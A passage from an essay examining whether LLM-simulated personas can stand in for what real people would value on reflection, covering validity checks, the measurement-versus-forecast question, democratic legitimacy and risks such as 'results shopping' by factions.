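Researchers should also make changes that ought to alter the agents' conclusions. They can replace the strongest arguments with irrelevant ones of the same length, or give the agents false evidence that favours the other side. If the agents reach the same conclusion, they were not responding to reasons. Even agents that respond to evidence and ignore the order in which they see it could differ from real people, who may not reliably do either.

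In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose early quality checks that researchers can run on simulated opinions without first collecting expensive survey data. Researchers have only checks like these for simulations of what people would value on reflection. The checks can expose a bad simulation, but one that passes them all may still be wrong about what people would value.

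### A forecast that nobody can check

In October 2026, Recht asked whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement has to be of something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast is a prediction of a future outcome. He considers the count of ballots for a candidate much more real than the percentage of likely voters who would choose that candidate today. He calls language models excellent at prediction and mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of registered economics trials with surprising accuracy. He says the academic disagreements are about measurement and interpretation.

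The claim that 70 per cent of people would, on reflection, give animals legal rights would be a measurement if people already had a disposition to reach that view, just as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in water. Chemists can test solubility by dissolving some sugar, but nobody can put a sample of people through fifty years of ideal reflection. If the order in which people hear arguments affects what they conclude, each person has many such dispositions, and a researcher must choose which to count.

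The claim that simulated people show what real people would value on reflection is no easier to defend as a forecast. People trust a weather forecaster because it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance. Vivalt could compare the models' predictions with the trial results, but nobody will ever be able to compare a forecast of reflective values with its outcome, so nobody can tell how accurate the forecaster is.

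Researchers can test part of the claim that simulated people show what real people would value on reflection by publishing a forecast of what a panel will think next year after a month of study, then holding the panel. The rest of the claim is only about the simulation: the agents reach certain views given a particular model, set of arguments and way of updating opinions. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, similarly recommend describing conclusions as conditional on the model's assumptions when political parties use simulations to explore how conformity or framing might change what people say in a group.

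### Whether simulated approval has any authority

Even a perfect simulation might not oblige anyone to accept its results. An exit poll can predict an election exactly, but the ballots determine who takes office. In *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), Agnew and colleagues review proposals to replace human participants with language models and argue that they conflict with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding that human participation serves. Better predictions would not answer this objection, because people who take part in a decision can also refuse, complain, or change the question.

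Defenders of simulated representation can reply that many people are absent anyway, and that a night-shift worker might prefer an imperfect stand-in, like those Jarrett and colleagues built, to none. Doctors similarly ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But the relatives know the patient, and doctors ask them only because the patient can't answer. Invented personas aren't based on anyone in particular, and most of the people they would represent can answer for themselves. The wiser future versions of those people can't be asked, so the comparison fits them better, but nobody knows them the way relatives know a patient.

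Simulated approval could also displace real approval. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, helping to form its opinion. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* adds that agencies short of money may let simulated consultation crowd out slower forms of public engagement.

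Novelli and colleagues propose rules for when political parties may use simulated focus groups. The rules depend on whether a group is meant to test messages or to show how people form political views together, and on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Purpose | Internal learning only | Limited, reversible decisions | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing messages | Prompted personas, or personas based on real data | Personas based on real data, or personas checked with people | Personas checked with people, and real evidence before deployment |
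| Learning how views form | Human-led group | Human-led group | Human-led group |

By these rules, a researcher may use personas to decide which of ten procedures to try on people first. A procedure meant to guide an AI system with millions of users would be a high-stakes case, in which simulations can inform what to test next but not what to deploy. Research on how people's values develop through discussion belongs in the bottom row, where no simulation is good enough. Novelli and colleagues wrote their rules for election campaigns, but the reasons behind them apply more strongly to reflective values, because mistakes about those values are harder to discover than a party's mistakes about its voters, which election results reveal.

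They also warn of "results shopping", where a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of producing the preferred answer, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A developer estimating humanity's considered values could do the same by trying different models, prompts and arguments. Publishing the design in advance and reporting every run would make this harder.

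Over time, parties could also lose the skill of listening to real voters, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Novelli and colleagues reject the comparison to earlier worries about calculators, because these skills take years of practice and a party can't rebuild them in the middle of a campaign. They accept that a party with no tradition of voter research might gain from a cheap simulation.

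Simulated reflection can still legitimately influence real decisions if it produces reasons that people then judge for themselves. If simulated citizens come to oppose factory farming, members of a real assembly can read their arguments, and if the arguments persuade them, the approval is their own. Real people could also vote to adopt a procedure that includes a simulated step, as long as they can later reject its results. But if living people have the final say, they will sometimes reject what their descendants would value most, like the Americans of 1800 in Yudkowsky's example. They can't use a simulation to identify those cases, because nobody can check whether it is right about their descendants.
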